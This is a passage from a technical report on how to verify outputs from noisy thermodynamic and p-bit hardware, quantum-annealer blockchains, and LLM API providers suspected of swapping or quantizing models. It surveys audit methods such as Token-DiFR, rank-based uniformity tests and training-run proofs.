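which states that the standard error must fit within a step of 1/2ᵏ. For a p-bit with σ = 1, 32 samples give 2.5 bits and 1,024 samples give 5. Each further bit takes four times as many samples, and 8 bits would take 65,536. The user can choose N while the model runs, which is convenient but also gives a dishonest operator an easy way to save time. An operator who draws 8 samples instead of 32 delivers one bit less. The test of squared errors would expose this within a single layer of a few hundred outputs.

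Extropic projects that Z1T would use 294.52 nanojoules to produce one token, with 8.74 used by Z1 and 285.78 by its companion chip, an FPGA. On this estimate, an Nvidia H100 GPU would use 139 times as much energy at 10% of its peak speed and 14 times as much at full speed. Both sides of the comparison exclude the final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. With that step on the FPGA, Z1T's estimate rises to about 136,400 nanojoules. The figures also omit the energy for moving data between the two chips, and the company has not worked out how many Z1 chips the model would need. The projected time is 58.8 microseconds per token, including 16 for sampling.

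### Splitting a Z1T run into exact and noisy parts

Repeating a whole Z1T run and comparing the results would be a poor way to verify it. Noise in the first layer changes the inputs to the second, and the differences carry through all 25 sampled layers. Z1 also picks each token by a random draw, so two runs soon produce different text even if the operator is honest.

A better approach is to record what passes between the chips and check each part using its own recorded inputs. The FPGA uses about 97% of the counted energy and does conventional digital work, such as adding each block's input back to its output. Given the same configuration and inputs, it should produce the same outputs, so the verifier can repeat this part and require an exact match. Extropic notes that a GPU could replace the FPGA, in which case the verifier would also have to reproduce the GPU's rounding, as Cankaya did.

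Only the sampled layers need a statistical test. Extropic assumes 13 femtojoules per sample, so 8.74 nanojoules is enough for about 672,000 samples, or 21,000 averages of 32 samples each. To find the correct mean for each average, the verifier multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds the bias and takes the tanh. This takes fewer than 100,000 multiplications per token, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. The calculation is this easy only because the design clamps the inputs.

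A verifier can learn little from a single average of 32 readings, but much more from all 21,000 averages together. If every average were shifted up or down by about 0.035, in a pattern the verifier doesn't know, the sum of squared errors would exceed its expected value by four standard deviations within one token. Over 10,000 tokens, which the model would produce in 0.6 seconds at the projected speed, the detectable shift falls to about 0.0035.

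The main obstacle is getting the data, because the plan has 25 sampled layers but only five transfers from Z1 back to the FPGA per token, so many intermediate results would never leave Z1. Exporting all 672,000 samples over one of the chip's 25.6-gigabit links would add about 26 microseconds to the 58.8. A verifier would probably ask for a few layers, chosen at random after the chip has computed them.

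The specification also has to state what each layer passes to the next. For some layers, Extropic describes streaming samples directly between parts of the chip. Suppose a p-bit with a mean of 0.5 feeds a second p-bit through a coupling of 2. If the second p-bit receives the average, its own mean is tanh(1) = 0.76. If it receives individual samples, its input switches between +2 and −2, so its mean is 0.5 × tanh(2) = 0.48. Either design is legitimate, but a verifier who assumed the wrong one would reject every honest run.

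### Solutions that the verifier can substitute back

Solutions of equations are easier to check than averages, because the verifier can substitute them into the equations without modelling the device. The main examples come from linear algebra.

The method goes back to Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra*. To solve Ax = b, where A is a d × d matrix, the user programs a device with continuous variables so that its energy is

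U(x) = ½ xᵀAx − bᵀx

This energy is lowest where Ax = b. At temperature T, noise makes x fluctuate around that point with a Gaussian distribution of mean A⁻¹b and covariance T·A⁻¹. The user waits for the device to reach equilibrium, then averages x over time to get the solution. To invert A, the user sets b to zero, measures the covariance of x, and divides it by T. The method requires A to be symmetric and positive definite, so that the energy rises in every direction from its minimum. For any other invertible matrix, the user can solve AᵀAx = Aᵀb instead.

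To check a claimed solution x to Ax = b, the verifier multiplies A by x and measures the residual, Ax − b. Suppose the equations are 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, whose solution is (1, 2), and the device returns (1.01, 1.99). Substituting gives 4.01 and 4.99 instead of 4 and 5. The length of the residual is 0.014, or 0.2% of the length of b.

For N independent samples, sampling noise alone produces a residual whose squared length averages T/N times the sum of A's diagonal entries. In the example, with T = 1 and 10,000 samples, the typical length is 0.02, so a residual of 0.014 is within the range expected from noise. The verifier can calculate this range without solving the equations.

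The error in x can be large even when the residual is small. For example, the equations x₁ = 1 and 0.001·x₂ = 0.001 have the solution (1, 1). The answer (1, 0) leaves a residual of only 0.1% of the length of b, although x₂ is completely wrong. In general, the relative error in x can be as large as the relative residual times the condition number κ, the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is 1,000 in this example. If the user needs x to within 1%, the specification should require a relative residual below 0.01/κ.

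To check a claimed inverse B of a d × d matrix A, the verifier can multiply A by B and compare the product with the identity matrix. The full product takes d³ multiplications, but Freivalds' algorithm takes only about 2d². After the prover has submitted B, the verifier picks a random vector v of +1s and −1s, computes A(Bv) and compares it with v. On average, the squared length of the difference equals the sum of the squared errors in AB, so a few random vectors give a good estimate of that sum. For d = 1,000, one vector takes 2 million multiplications instead of a billion.

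This check also catches a badly set temperature. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that injected noise sets the effective temperature in the prototype's type of circuit. If that temperature is 5% too high, every entry of the inverse is 5% too large, and so is the product. The solution of Ax = b is unaffected, because the mean doesn't depend on temperature.

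### Accuracy on the prototype

Aifer and colleagues tested error mitigation, their method of rounding matrix entries up or down at random, on the eight-cell circuit board that Melanson and colleagues built. The 20% reduction in error comes from averages over ten repetitions with an 8 × 8 matrix. The absolute error appears only in a graph, so a verifier can't tell from the 20% figure how large a residual to allow.

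The board's capacitors limit its accuracy because they allow only four values for the diagonal entries of a matrix (1.0, 3.2, 4.3 and 6.5) and three for the others (−0.47, 0 and 0.47). Suppose a user wants to invert a 2 × 2 matrix with 3.2 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. If the board rounds 0.2 to 0, the inverse it computes is wrong, and multiplying that inverse by the original matrix gives off-diagonal entries of 0.063 instead of 0. Taking more samples does not remove this error. With mitigation, the board uses 0.47 for about 43% of the samples and 0 for the rest, and the largest error in the product falls to 0.005.

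That calculation assumes perfect sampling and exactly the right mix of settings. In the experiment, Aifer and colleagues drew only four rounded matrices, which may be one reason for the smaller improvement. Sampling noise also limits accuracy, so even a perfect device would typically be off by 3% when estimating the inverse of an 8 × 8 identity matrix from 10,000 independent samples.

### The cost of checking compared with solving

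Whether a residual check takes relatively little computation depends on what the verifier compares it with. The table uses the growth rates that Aifer and colleagues derived for their thermodynamic methods and listed for the best conventional ones. ε is the allowed error, and ω is about 2.3. The last column gives the computation needed to check a solution by substitution on a conventional computer.

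| Task | Thermodynamic device | Conventional computer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve Ax = b | dκ²/ε² | d^ω or d²√κ, whichever is less | d² |
| Invert A | d²κ/ε² | d^ω | d² |
| Find the determinant of A | dκ(ln κ)³/ε² | d^ω | No equation to substitute into |

The textbook method, LU decomposition, takes on the order of d³ steps, so for a matrix with 1,000 rows, checking a solution takes roughly a thousandth as many steps as finding it. The advantage is smaller against conjugate gradient, the method behind the d²√κ entry, which multiplies the matrix by a vector about √κ times. Each multiplication takes as much work as a check, so if κ is 100, checking takes about a tenth as much work as solving.

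With the thermodynamic device, checking an answer may take longer than computing it if the matrix is large enough, because the predicted solving time grows in proportion to d while the checking time grows with d². This prediction rests on theory and simulations, and it assumes hardware that grows with the problem. Each extra decimal digit of precision also makes the computation take 100 times as long. But if the speedup does materialize, checking every answer on a digital processor would cancel it.

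The verifier could then check a random sample of the answers. If the prover solves many systems with the same A, the verifier can also check answers with less computation by picking a secret vector u of random +1s and −1s and computing uᵀA once. For each new answer x, it compares (uᵀA)x with uᵀb, which takes about 2d operations. On average, the squared difference equals the squared length of the residual, Ax − b. With ten secret vectors and d = 1,000, checking each answer takes about 20,000 operations instead of a million.

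Larger algorithms can contain many such solves. *Thermodynamic Algorithms for Quadratic Programming* (2024) describes a loop between the device and a digital processor that repeats until the solution is good enough. The verifier can test the final answer against the conditions that define an optimum and ignore the steps in between. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) proposes using the same kind of solver in AI training, where testing the final result is harder because there is no equation that a trained model must satisfy.

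A determinant has no such equation either. The device estimates it by measuring the work needed to change one energy function into another, and the result is a single number. To check it, the verifier would have to compute the determinant again or get more information from the prover.

None of these checks shows whether a conventional computer did the work, which is a separate matter.

### Noisy processors that check one another

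A verifier that has neither a formula for the correct average nor an equation to substitute the output into can still run the job on a second device and compare averages. *Blockchain with proof of quantum work* (Amin, Raymond and colleagues at D-Wave, 2026) describes the most complete working system of this kind, a blockchain whose users check one another's noisy results from quantum annealers.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, stored in a chain of blocks. To add a block in Bitcoin, a "miner" must find a number, the nonce, that makes the block's hash (a scrambled digest of the block) begin with a required number of zeros. Finding such a nonce takes a huge number of attempts, but anyone can check it by computing a single hash. Every computer must get exactly the same hash for a given block, which seems to rule out noisy hardware.

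Amin and colleagues get repeatable bits from averages. A conventional hash of the block and nonce seeds a pseudorandom generator, which sets the couplings of a 128-qubit network. An annealer runs this network many times within one second of processor time and measures how often each connected pair of qubits has the same value. The system adds up these correlations with random weights, also derived from the block. The bit is 0 if the sum is below zero and 1 otherwise. Different sets of weights give further bits, and the miner needs 32 or 64 of them to be 0.

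A bit is reliable when its sum is far from zero compared with the measurement noise. The bit is wrong about 0.1% of the time when the sum is three standard deviations from zero, 2.3% at two, 16% at one, and 50% at zero. In the experiments, repeat measurements typically reproduced more than 99% of the bits. The unreliable bits were those with sums near zero, particularly when an annealer of a different generation checked them.

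Even so, the whole hash would often fail to match exactly. If each bit had an independent 99% chance of matching, all 32 bits would match 72% of the time, and all 64 only 53%. Tolerating a few wrong bits would let cheats skip part of the work.

The more refined rule therefore weights each mismatch by how surprising it is. The validator uses its own measurement to estimate how likely each bit is to be wrong. A mismatch in a bit only 0.1 standard deviations from the threshold counts as 1.1 bits of doubt, while a mismatch in one 3 standard deviations away counts as 9.5. The validator adds up the doubt across all bits and rejects the block if the total exceeds a limit, which Amin and colleagues set between 1 and 3. A cheater would need to know which bits are uncertain, which takes a quantum computer to determine accurately.

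Honest validators will still disagree occasionally. Bitcoin users follow the chain with the most work and ignore any chain that contains an invalid block, so under Bitcoin's rules a user whose annealer wrongly rejected one block would be permanently cut off from everyone else. In the new system, a rejected block counts as −1 and an accepted one as +1. After the user accepts two more blocks on that chain, it totals +1 from the rejected block onwards, and the user can rejoin it. A variant gives each accepted block less credit the more doubt the validator has.

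The team tested the system on four D-Wave processors in the United States and Canada:

| Rule for counting blocks | Bits | Broadcast blocks that entered the agreed chain |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 32 | About 70% |
| +1 or −1 | 64 | 53% |
| Weighted by doubt (simulated from measured error rates) | 64 | Nearly 75% |
| Weighted by doubt, with bits that are harder to guess | 32 | 34% |

The last row shows the drawback of guarding against a shortcut. The correlation between two qubits depends partly on the coupling between them, so a miner can guess some bits without using an annealer. The team removed the predictable part by choosing different weights. This also made the sums smaller relative to the noise, and the annealers disagreed more often.

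The tests covered hundreds of thousands of validations but not mining. Finding 32 zeros would take about 4 billion attempts, or 136 years at one second each. Amin and colleagues instead ran an annealer on a random nonce and chose the signs of the weights so that the bits came out as required. They argue that this leaves the statistics of the chain unchanged. They also assumed honest users and no network delays, so the tests show that noisy machines can maintain a common record, but not that the record would survive an attack.

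### What p-bit chips could borrow

Most of this scheme would work with p-bits, because the same pairwise correlations describe an Ising model. Two chips could compare a few dozen bits instead of millions of averages. For sums that follow a bell curve around zero, two runs get different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between their sums. For a disagreement rate of 1%, the noise in each sum must be about 2.2% of the sum's typical size, which takes about 20,000 independent samples if the pairwise correlations are typically around 0.3. Z1 would draw these samples in 0.4 milliseconds at its quoted rate if every sweep gave an independent sample. Differences between chips would add to the disagreement.

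The distribution must have correlations to measure. Amin and colleagues point out that random quantum circuits are unsuitable because all their simple averages are close to zero. A p-bit network programmed to produce fair coin tosses would fail for the same reason, since every sum would lie at the threshold.

The verifier also needs a trusted chip, and agreement between two chips does not prove that either is right. The D-Wave team chose different annealing times for the two processor generations to make their results match as often as possible. Two p-bit chips from the same factory could share a fault and give matching wrong results. The D-Wave team placed each problem at a random position on the processor and flipped the signs of randomly chosen qubits, which would help expose faults tied to particular circuits. To detect a fault common to the whole design, the verifier needs test problems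 small enough to solve exactly.

The claim that a result proves *quantum* work depends on evidence that conventional computers cannot calculate the annealers' correlations accurately enough. The claim does not carry over to p-bit chips, because a GPU can run the same Gibbs sampling and produce the same averages. Amin and colleagues suggest that the calculation may not strictly have to be this hard, as long as conventional computers are too expensive to compete. For p-bits, that would depend on an energy advantage that Extropic has so far only estimated.

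## Checking generated outputs

To check whether a generated token, image or molecule came from the specified model, the verifier has to use the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs, because the output has no correct value to compare it with and no equation to satisfy. A chemist can check that a generated molecule is stable, but many models could have produced it. The verifier can take a shortcut on GPUs, because their random choices come from a seeded generator.

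### Replaying the random choice on a GPU

The strongest method for language models is Token-DiFR. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for checking text from an untrusted provider. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Most serving software then picks a token by the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, multiplies that number by the temperature setting, and adds the result to the logit. It then outputs the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

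Here is an example with three tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.574 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fox | 0.0 | 0.078 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The model outputs "dog". A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers, and it can compute all the logits by running a trusted copy of the model once over the finished text. It adds each token's random number to its logit and scores the provider's token by how far its total falls below the highest total. The score is 0 for "dog", and would have been 0.3 for "cat" or 2.7 for "fox". Rounding differences can make an honest provider choose a different token, but usually only when two totals are nearly tied, so an honest provider's scores stay close to zero.

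In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They also tried to detect a provider that saves money through quantization, in this case storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a batch of text from the altered model scores worse than an honest batch. For the hardest of their three models, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens per batch. When they allowed at most 1% false alarms, the corresponding figure was 0.977, where 0.5 is chance, and it rose to 1.0000 with 1,000 tokens per batch.

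Subtler changes required more text to detect. The verifier needed about 10,000 tokens to reliably detect that the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits. Even with that many tokens, it could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, because it had to accept honest results from several GPU setups. When the provider and verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough.

Only the column of random numbers depends on the seed. If a chip's own noise picks the token, the verifier can still compute the logits and probabilities, but "cat", "dog" and "fox" all become acceptable answers. The verifier could average log(1/p) over many returned tokens, where p is each token's probability. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes 5 to 10 times as many samples as with Token-DiFR. A provider can also cheat by adjusting the temperature until the average matches what the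 verifier expects. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with a 4-bit model, the average detected the model little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

The other method, Activation-DiFR, needs no seed. The provider sends a compressed copy of the model's internal values, and the verifier compares it with a copy it computes itself. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The method checks the calculation but not how the tokens were chosen, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send matching internal values.

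### Keeping the last choice digital

A designer can keep most of the benefit of a seed by having the noisy chip do the calculation and a digital circuit select the final output. In Extropic's Z1T, for example, the companion FPGA could pick each token with seeded random numbers. Each pick would take one pseudorandom number per token in the vocabulary, which adds little to the work of scoring all of them.

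The verifier's logits would still differ from the chip's, because the chip computes with noisy averages. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. If noise changes the difference between their logits by about 0.1, the chip and the verifier choose different tokens about 2% of the time. If it changes the difference by about 1, they disagree about 18% of the time. The operator can avoid these disagreements by recording the averages that leave the chip. The verifier then starts from the recorded averages, repeats the final token choice almost exactly, and checks the averages with a statistical test.

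The verifier should choose the seed after the prompt is fixed. If the provider could choose the seed, it could try different ones until it got the output it wanted. In the example, getting "fox" would take about 13 attempts.

This approach needs a separate last step. A p-bit network holds the image it generates in the p-bits themselves, and every sweep resamples them.

### Auditing on a machine with pseudorandom p-bits

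For images, the verifier could run its audits on a machine whose p-bits all use seeded generators. On the million-p-bit machine that Aadit and colleagues built, a p-bit with input x becomes +1 if tanh(x) + r is positive and −1 if it is negative, where r is a pseudorandom number between −1 and 1. With x = 0.5, tanh(x) is 0.46, so r = −0.3 gives +1 and r = −0.6 gives −1. A verifier who knows r can therefore predict every update.

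The machine has most of what a replay needs. It uses fixed-point arithmetic, so the order of additions doesn't change the result unless a number overflows. Its 18 FPGAs update the same group of p-bits at the same time and stop together, so their final states are aligned. For some experiments, the team programmed a GPU with the same type of random number generator and the same tanh table as the hardware, and used it to compare average energies. Those averages should agree even between runs with different seeds, so the comparison doesn't establish that the machine can repeat a run bit for bit. A verifier should ask for a demonstration of this before relying on replay.

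A replay would probably fail at three million sweeps per second, which is beyond the machine's timing limits. Which signals arrive late may depend on temperature and supply voltage, and the seed does not control either of these.

The prover could save the states of the p-bits and their generators at regular intervals. The verifier could then rerun only a few intervals, chosen at random, and require the results to match the saved states exactly. The state of a million p-bits takes up 125 kilobytes, and if each p-bit had its own 32-bit generator, the generators' states would add 4 megabytes. An interval of 1,000 sweeps contains a billion updates, which the machine performs in a millisecond.

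Such an audit can confirm the couplings, the update schedule and the number of sweeps, but it doesn't test the noise in a physical chip that serves customers. A provider could also run the audited jobs correctly and cheat on the others. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same weakness in a simpler audit of language models, which sets the temperature to zero. The model then always outputs its top-scoring token, so the verifier needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could pass by serving the right model only at that temperature. The team used this audit to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. One service's outputs resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the service advertised. Two others diverged at least partly because they used an older prompt format.

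### Testing the distribution of answers

Tests of the output distribution need no seed, so they work equally well when the noise is physical. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose one that sends only ordinary-looking prompts:

1. The verifier sends 100 prompts to the service, once each.
2. A trusted copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.
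3. The verifier scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the token's rank in the trusted copy's predictions, then averages these over the answer.
4. For each prompt, the verifier calculates the share of the 100 trusted answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. It tests whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

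If the service's answer scores higher than 73 trusted answers and ties with two, its share falls between 0.73 and 0.75. When both models are the same, every share is about equally likely. The verifier sorts the shares, compares them with the evenly spaced values 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, and adds up the squared differences. It rejects the service if an honest service would produce a total at least that large less than 5% of the time.

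Zhu and colleagues varied the fraction of answers that came from a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's detection rates. When the substitutes were 4-bit versions of three models, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For 8-bit versions, they were 5%, 5% and 13%. The test wrongly flags about 5% of honest services, so an average of 5% means it did not detect the substitution.

They compared it with model equality testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. This test collects several answers per prompt from the service and from the trusted copy, and counts the positions at which two answers have different characters. If the models are the same, an answer from the service and one from the trusted copy should differ, on average, as much as two answers from the same source. With the same budget of 100 requests, split into 10 prompts with 10 answers each, the test detected the 4-bit versions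 less often (21%, 50% and 63%). It was also sensitive to formatting. It flagged one commercial service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Honest services also choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, and each choice changes the distribution of outputs. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the verifier scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would typically write. It then finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. It flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold that honest copies of the model rarely exceed under any of 16 to 19 common settings. In the main tests, this threshold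 was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a provider that answered only some of them with another model:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
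| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The results in the last row did not improve with 400 requests. At a replacement rate of 1%, a batch of 200 would contain about two substituted answers, too few to exceed any of the thresholds by themselves. Mei and colleagues also calibrated the rank test and model equality testing on the same range of honest settings. With short answers and 10% replaced by the main substitutes, neither test detected anything. Tolerating honest variation also limits their own audit, which counts some compressed weights as legitimate. With short answers, it flagged services using 4-bit weights in about 1% of audits or fewer. A customer who wants the full-precision model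 would therefore need a different test.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences, so the counts can help identify the model. They ask the service five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and they combine the five p-values with a formula that gives the most weight to the smallest. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

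They tested 240 pairs of claimed and actual models. For each of the four claimed models they studied in more detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost at most 5 cents. These results are for providers that replace every answer. If a provider replaces one answer in ten, the difference between the distributions is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many requests. A provider that recognizes the five questions can also pass by sending them to the correct model. An honest service can fail if it changes the system prompt or other settings.

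A distribution test would suit a sampling chip, because the verifier needs only output counts and a trusted source of samples. But an operator can still hide information in outputs with exactly the right distribution, by using a secret message instead of noise to choose among acceptable outputs. Unlike this test, a shared seed leaves the operator little room for such choices.

### Image generation as a chain of sampling steps

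Extropic generates images with a denoising thermodynamic model, which splits one hard sampling problem into a series of easier ones. To train it, the designer adds noise to real images in stages, for example by flipping each black or white pixel with 10% probability at each stage. The model learns to reverse one stage at a time. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and runs the reverse steps in order.

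In each reverse step, the chip holds the noisy image x fixed and samples a slightly cleaner image y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given x is proportional to the probability of y as an image at that stage, multiplied by the probability that noise would turn y into x. Programming the second factor requires only a coupling of ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.10 between each pixel of x and the same pixel of y. The couplings among the pixels of y, their biases, and extra hidden p-bits connected to them represent the first factor, which is what the model has learned about images.

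The clamped image holds most pixels near their current values, so a step rarely has to move between very different images. This helps the step mix faster than a single network that produces the whole image from nothing. Extropic has so far run the method only in simulation.

### Why image scores don't test the distribution

The usual quality score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts each image to a list of features. The score then compares the generated images with real ones, using only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

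FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A feature that is always +1 or −1, equally often, therefore gets a perfect score against a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, even though the two distributions have nothing in common.

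FID also compares the outputs with a reference set of real images, whereas verification requires comparing them with what the specified model would produce, including its flaws. A prover could therefore get an excellent score by returning stored photographs from the reference set, or by secretly using a better model.

The verifier might instead try to calculate the probability of each image, as the text audits do for tokens. A language model normalizes its probabilities by summing over its vocabulary, which typically has on the order of 100,000 tokens. In a Boltzmann network, the probability of output y given a clamped input x is

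P(y | x) = Σ_w exp(−E(x, w, y)) / Z(x)

where w stands for the states of the hidden p-bits and the temperature is 1. The normalizing constant Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over every combination of hidden and output states. For a patch of 4,900 free p-bits, it has about 10¹⁴⁷⁵ terms. The probability of the finished image is harder still, because it also requires a sum over every possible sequence of intermediate images.

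Small steps are an exception. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* that the sum over hidden p-bits has a simple formula if no two of them are connected. The verifier then only has to sum over the output states, about a million for 20 output p-bits. A program made of many such steps would be much easier to check than one that redraws a whole image at once.

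For larger steps, the verifier could adapt the rank test. The normalizing constant Z(x) is the same for every output from a given noisy image, so the verifier can rank outputs by energy alone. The operator would report the hidden states as well as the image, and a trusted simulator would produce 100 reference samples from the same noisy image. Suppose, for simplicity, that 4,900 unconnected p-bits each have a bias of 1, and the chip runs 5% too hot. The average energy then rises by 2.2 standard deviations, so most of the chip's samples rank above nearly all the reference samples, and a few steps are enough to detect the fault. The test would miss errors that leave the distribution of energies unchanged.

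Simulation would use most of the energy in an audit. Checking 100 steps against 100 reference samples each means simulating 10,000 steps. If a GPU needs 10,000 times as much energy as the chip, as Extropic estimates, one audit would use as much energy as 100 million steps on the chip, enough to generate 12.5 million images at eight steps per image.

### How errors add up along the chain

A verifier who checks each step separately can use the per-step errors to bound the error in the final image. If each step is within ε of its specification in total variation distance for every input, then the output after L steps is within Lε of the specified distribution. This holds because applying the same step to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so each step adds at most ε to the error.

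This limit is often pessimistic. Take a step that should flip a single p-bit with probability 0.1, using the coupling of 1.10 from the image example. If the hardware rounds the coupling to 1, the p-bit flips with probability 0.119, so ε is 0.019. The table shows the error in the p-bit's final state when it starts at +1:

| Steps | Limit Lε | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.037 |
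| 20 | 0.38 | 0.004 |

The error shrinks because each step discards some information about its input. Amico and colleagues express this with a contraction coefficient ρ, the largest fraction of a difference between two input distributions that survives a step. If every step has the same ρ below 1, the error stays below ε/(1 − ρ) however long the chain is. In the example, ρ is 0.8, so the error stays below 0.096. Each step of an image generator keeps most of the picture, so the error shrinks less and a verifier should allow for the full Lε.

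The limit means that step-by-step testing takes many samples. For an eight-step image to stay within 0.1, each step has to be within 0.0125. A test whose sample count grows with 1/ε² then needs 64 times as many samples per step as it would at 0.1, and 512 times as many for all eight steps.

KL divergence gives a better rate. Amico and colleagues use the fact that the divergence for the whole sequence of states is exactly the sum of the average divergences of the individual steps. The clamping test that redraws one p-bit at a time also works with KL divergence. If every step has the approximate tensorization property this test needs, the verifier could pick a random step each time and check the eight-step chain with only about eight times as many redraws as checking a single step.

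The verifier has to record the intermediate images for this. Amico and colleagues estimate that reading states out of Z1 takes as much energy as 100 to 1,000 sweeps. If each step runs for 1,000 sweeps, reading out its result adds 10% to 100% to the sampling energy. They also expect Z1 to perform only 1 to 10 million sweeps per second. If so, sampling times based on the 50 MHz that Extropic quotes elsewhere would be 5 to 50 times too short.

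### Errors from compiling the program

Compilation introduces some of the error before the chip runs. Extropic's compiler replaces each step of a program with a small Boltzmann network whose inputs are clamped, and adjusts the couplings so that the network's outputs approximate those of the original step. Amico and colleagues attribute the remaining error to three causes. The network may have too few hidden p-bits, connections or coupling strengths to represent the step. The fitting may stop too early. For large networks, the fitting also relies on samples that may not have mixed.

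A step compiled for general use can be less accurate in a particular program. Suppose the compiler trains a step with two input bits on all four input settings equally often, but the program uses one setting 90% of the time. The step's average KL divergence in the program can then be up to 3.6 times its average in training.

Z1 complicates checking further because each connection has a separate coupling for each direction. The chip samples from the intended Boltzmann distribution only if the two couplings on each connection are equal. If they differ, it generally settles into another distribution for which no formula is known.

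Amico and colleagues tested the compiler on five kinds of program, including a random walk, a population model and a simulator of financial markets. All the tests ran in software, so they did not cover faults in a physical chip.

After fitting the steps separately, the compiler can also train them together so that their errors cancel in the final output. Individual steps may then differ from the original program by design, and a verifier who compared each step with that program could reject a chip that produces the right outputs. Step-by-step checks therefore have to use the compiled couplings as their specification. The difference between the compiled and original programs needs a separate test, which can run on an ordinary computer if the program is small enough to simulate.

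## Checking a training run

The checks described above take a network's couplings and biases as given. Training sets those values, so a customer or regulator may also want evidence that the declared model was trained on the declared data with the declared method. The largest models proposed for these chips have so far been trained on conventional digital hardware.

Extropic trained its Z1T language models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. It does not name the hardware it used, but it measures the training in floating-point operations, and users cannot get a Z1 before 2027. It has published its training recipes and the weights of one of the larger models. The longest training runs took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations each. A GPU that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would repeat one in under an hour and a half, although GPUs handle sparse layers like Z1T's less efficiently.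 Repeating a run exactly would require the data order as well as the details needed to repeat inference exactly.

*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) presents the denoising model for image generation. The paper's results are based on simulations and a tested random-number circuit, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. A verifier who has the random seed can repeat simulated training.

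In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) also trained a thermodynamic computer in simulation. He first trained an ordinary neural network to classify images, then adjusted the simulated computer's parameters until its noisy motion was likely to reproduce the network's internal values. The resulting parameters are meant for a physical device. A verifier could repeat the simulation exactly, but would still have to test whether the physical device behaves like the simulated one.

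### Training proofs for GPUs

Earlier methods for verifying training on conventional hardware each had a serious limitation. Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a calculation without repeating it, but the calculation has to be deterministic, and the proofs take a lot of computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that adds as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to generate a single token. An extension to training covers only methods that adjust a small part of the model. Another approach, VTUNE, plants a hidden pattern in the training data and tests the finished model for its effect. It catches a provider who skips the training altogether, but not one who does only part of it.

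Rounding differences between GPUs make it harder to check a training run by re-executing it. Badash and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme by Srivastava and colleagues that rounds intermediate results to stop these differences from building up, but the provider has to store many rounding decisions. Other schemes force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows it down.

Jin and colleagues' own system, AFTUNE, divides the record of a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider saves the values at the edges of each block and sends the client their hashes, which commit the provider to those values. After the run, the client picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which software it is running, repeats those blocks and compares the results with the saved values.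 Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider cannot start a block from values other than those the previous block produced.

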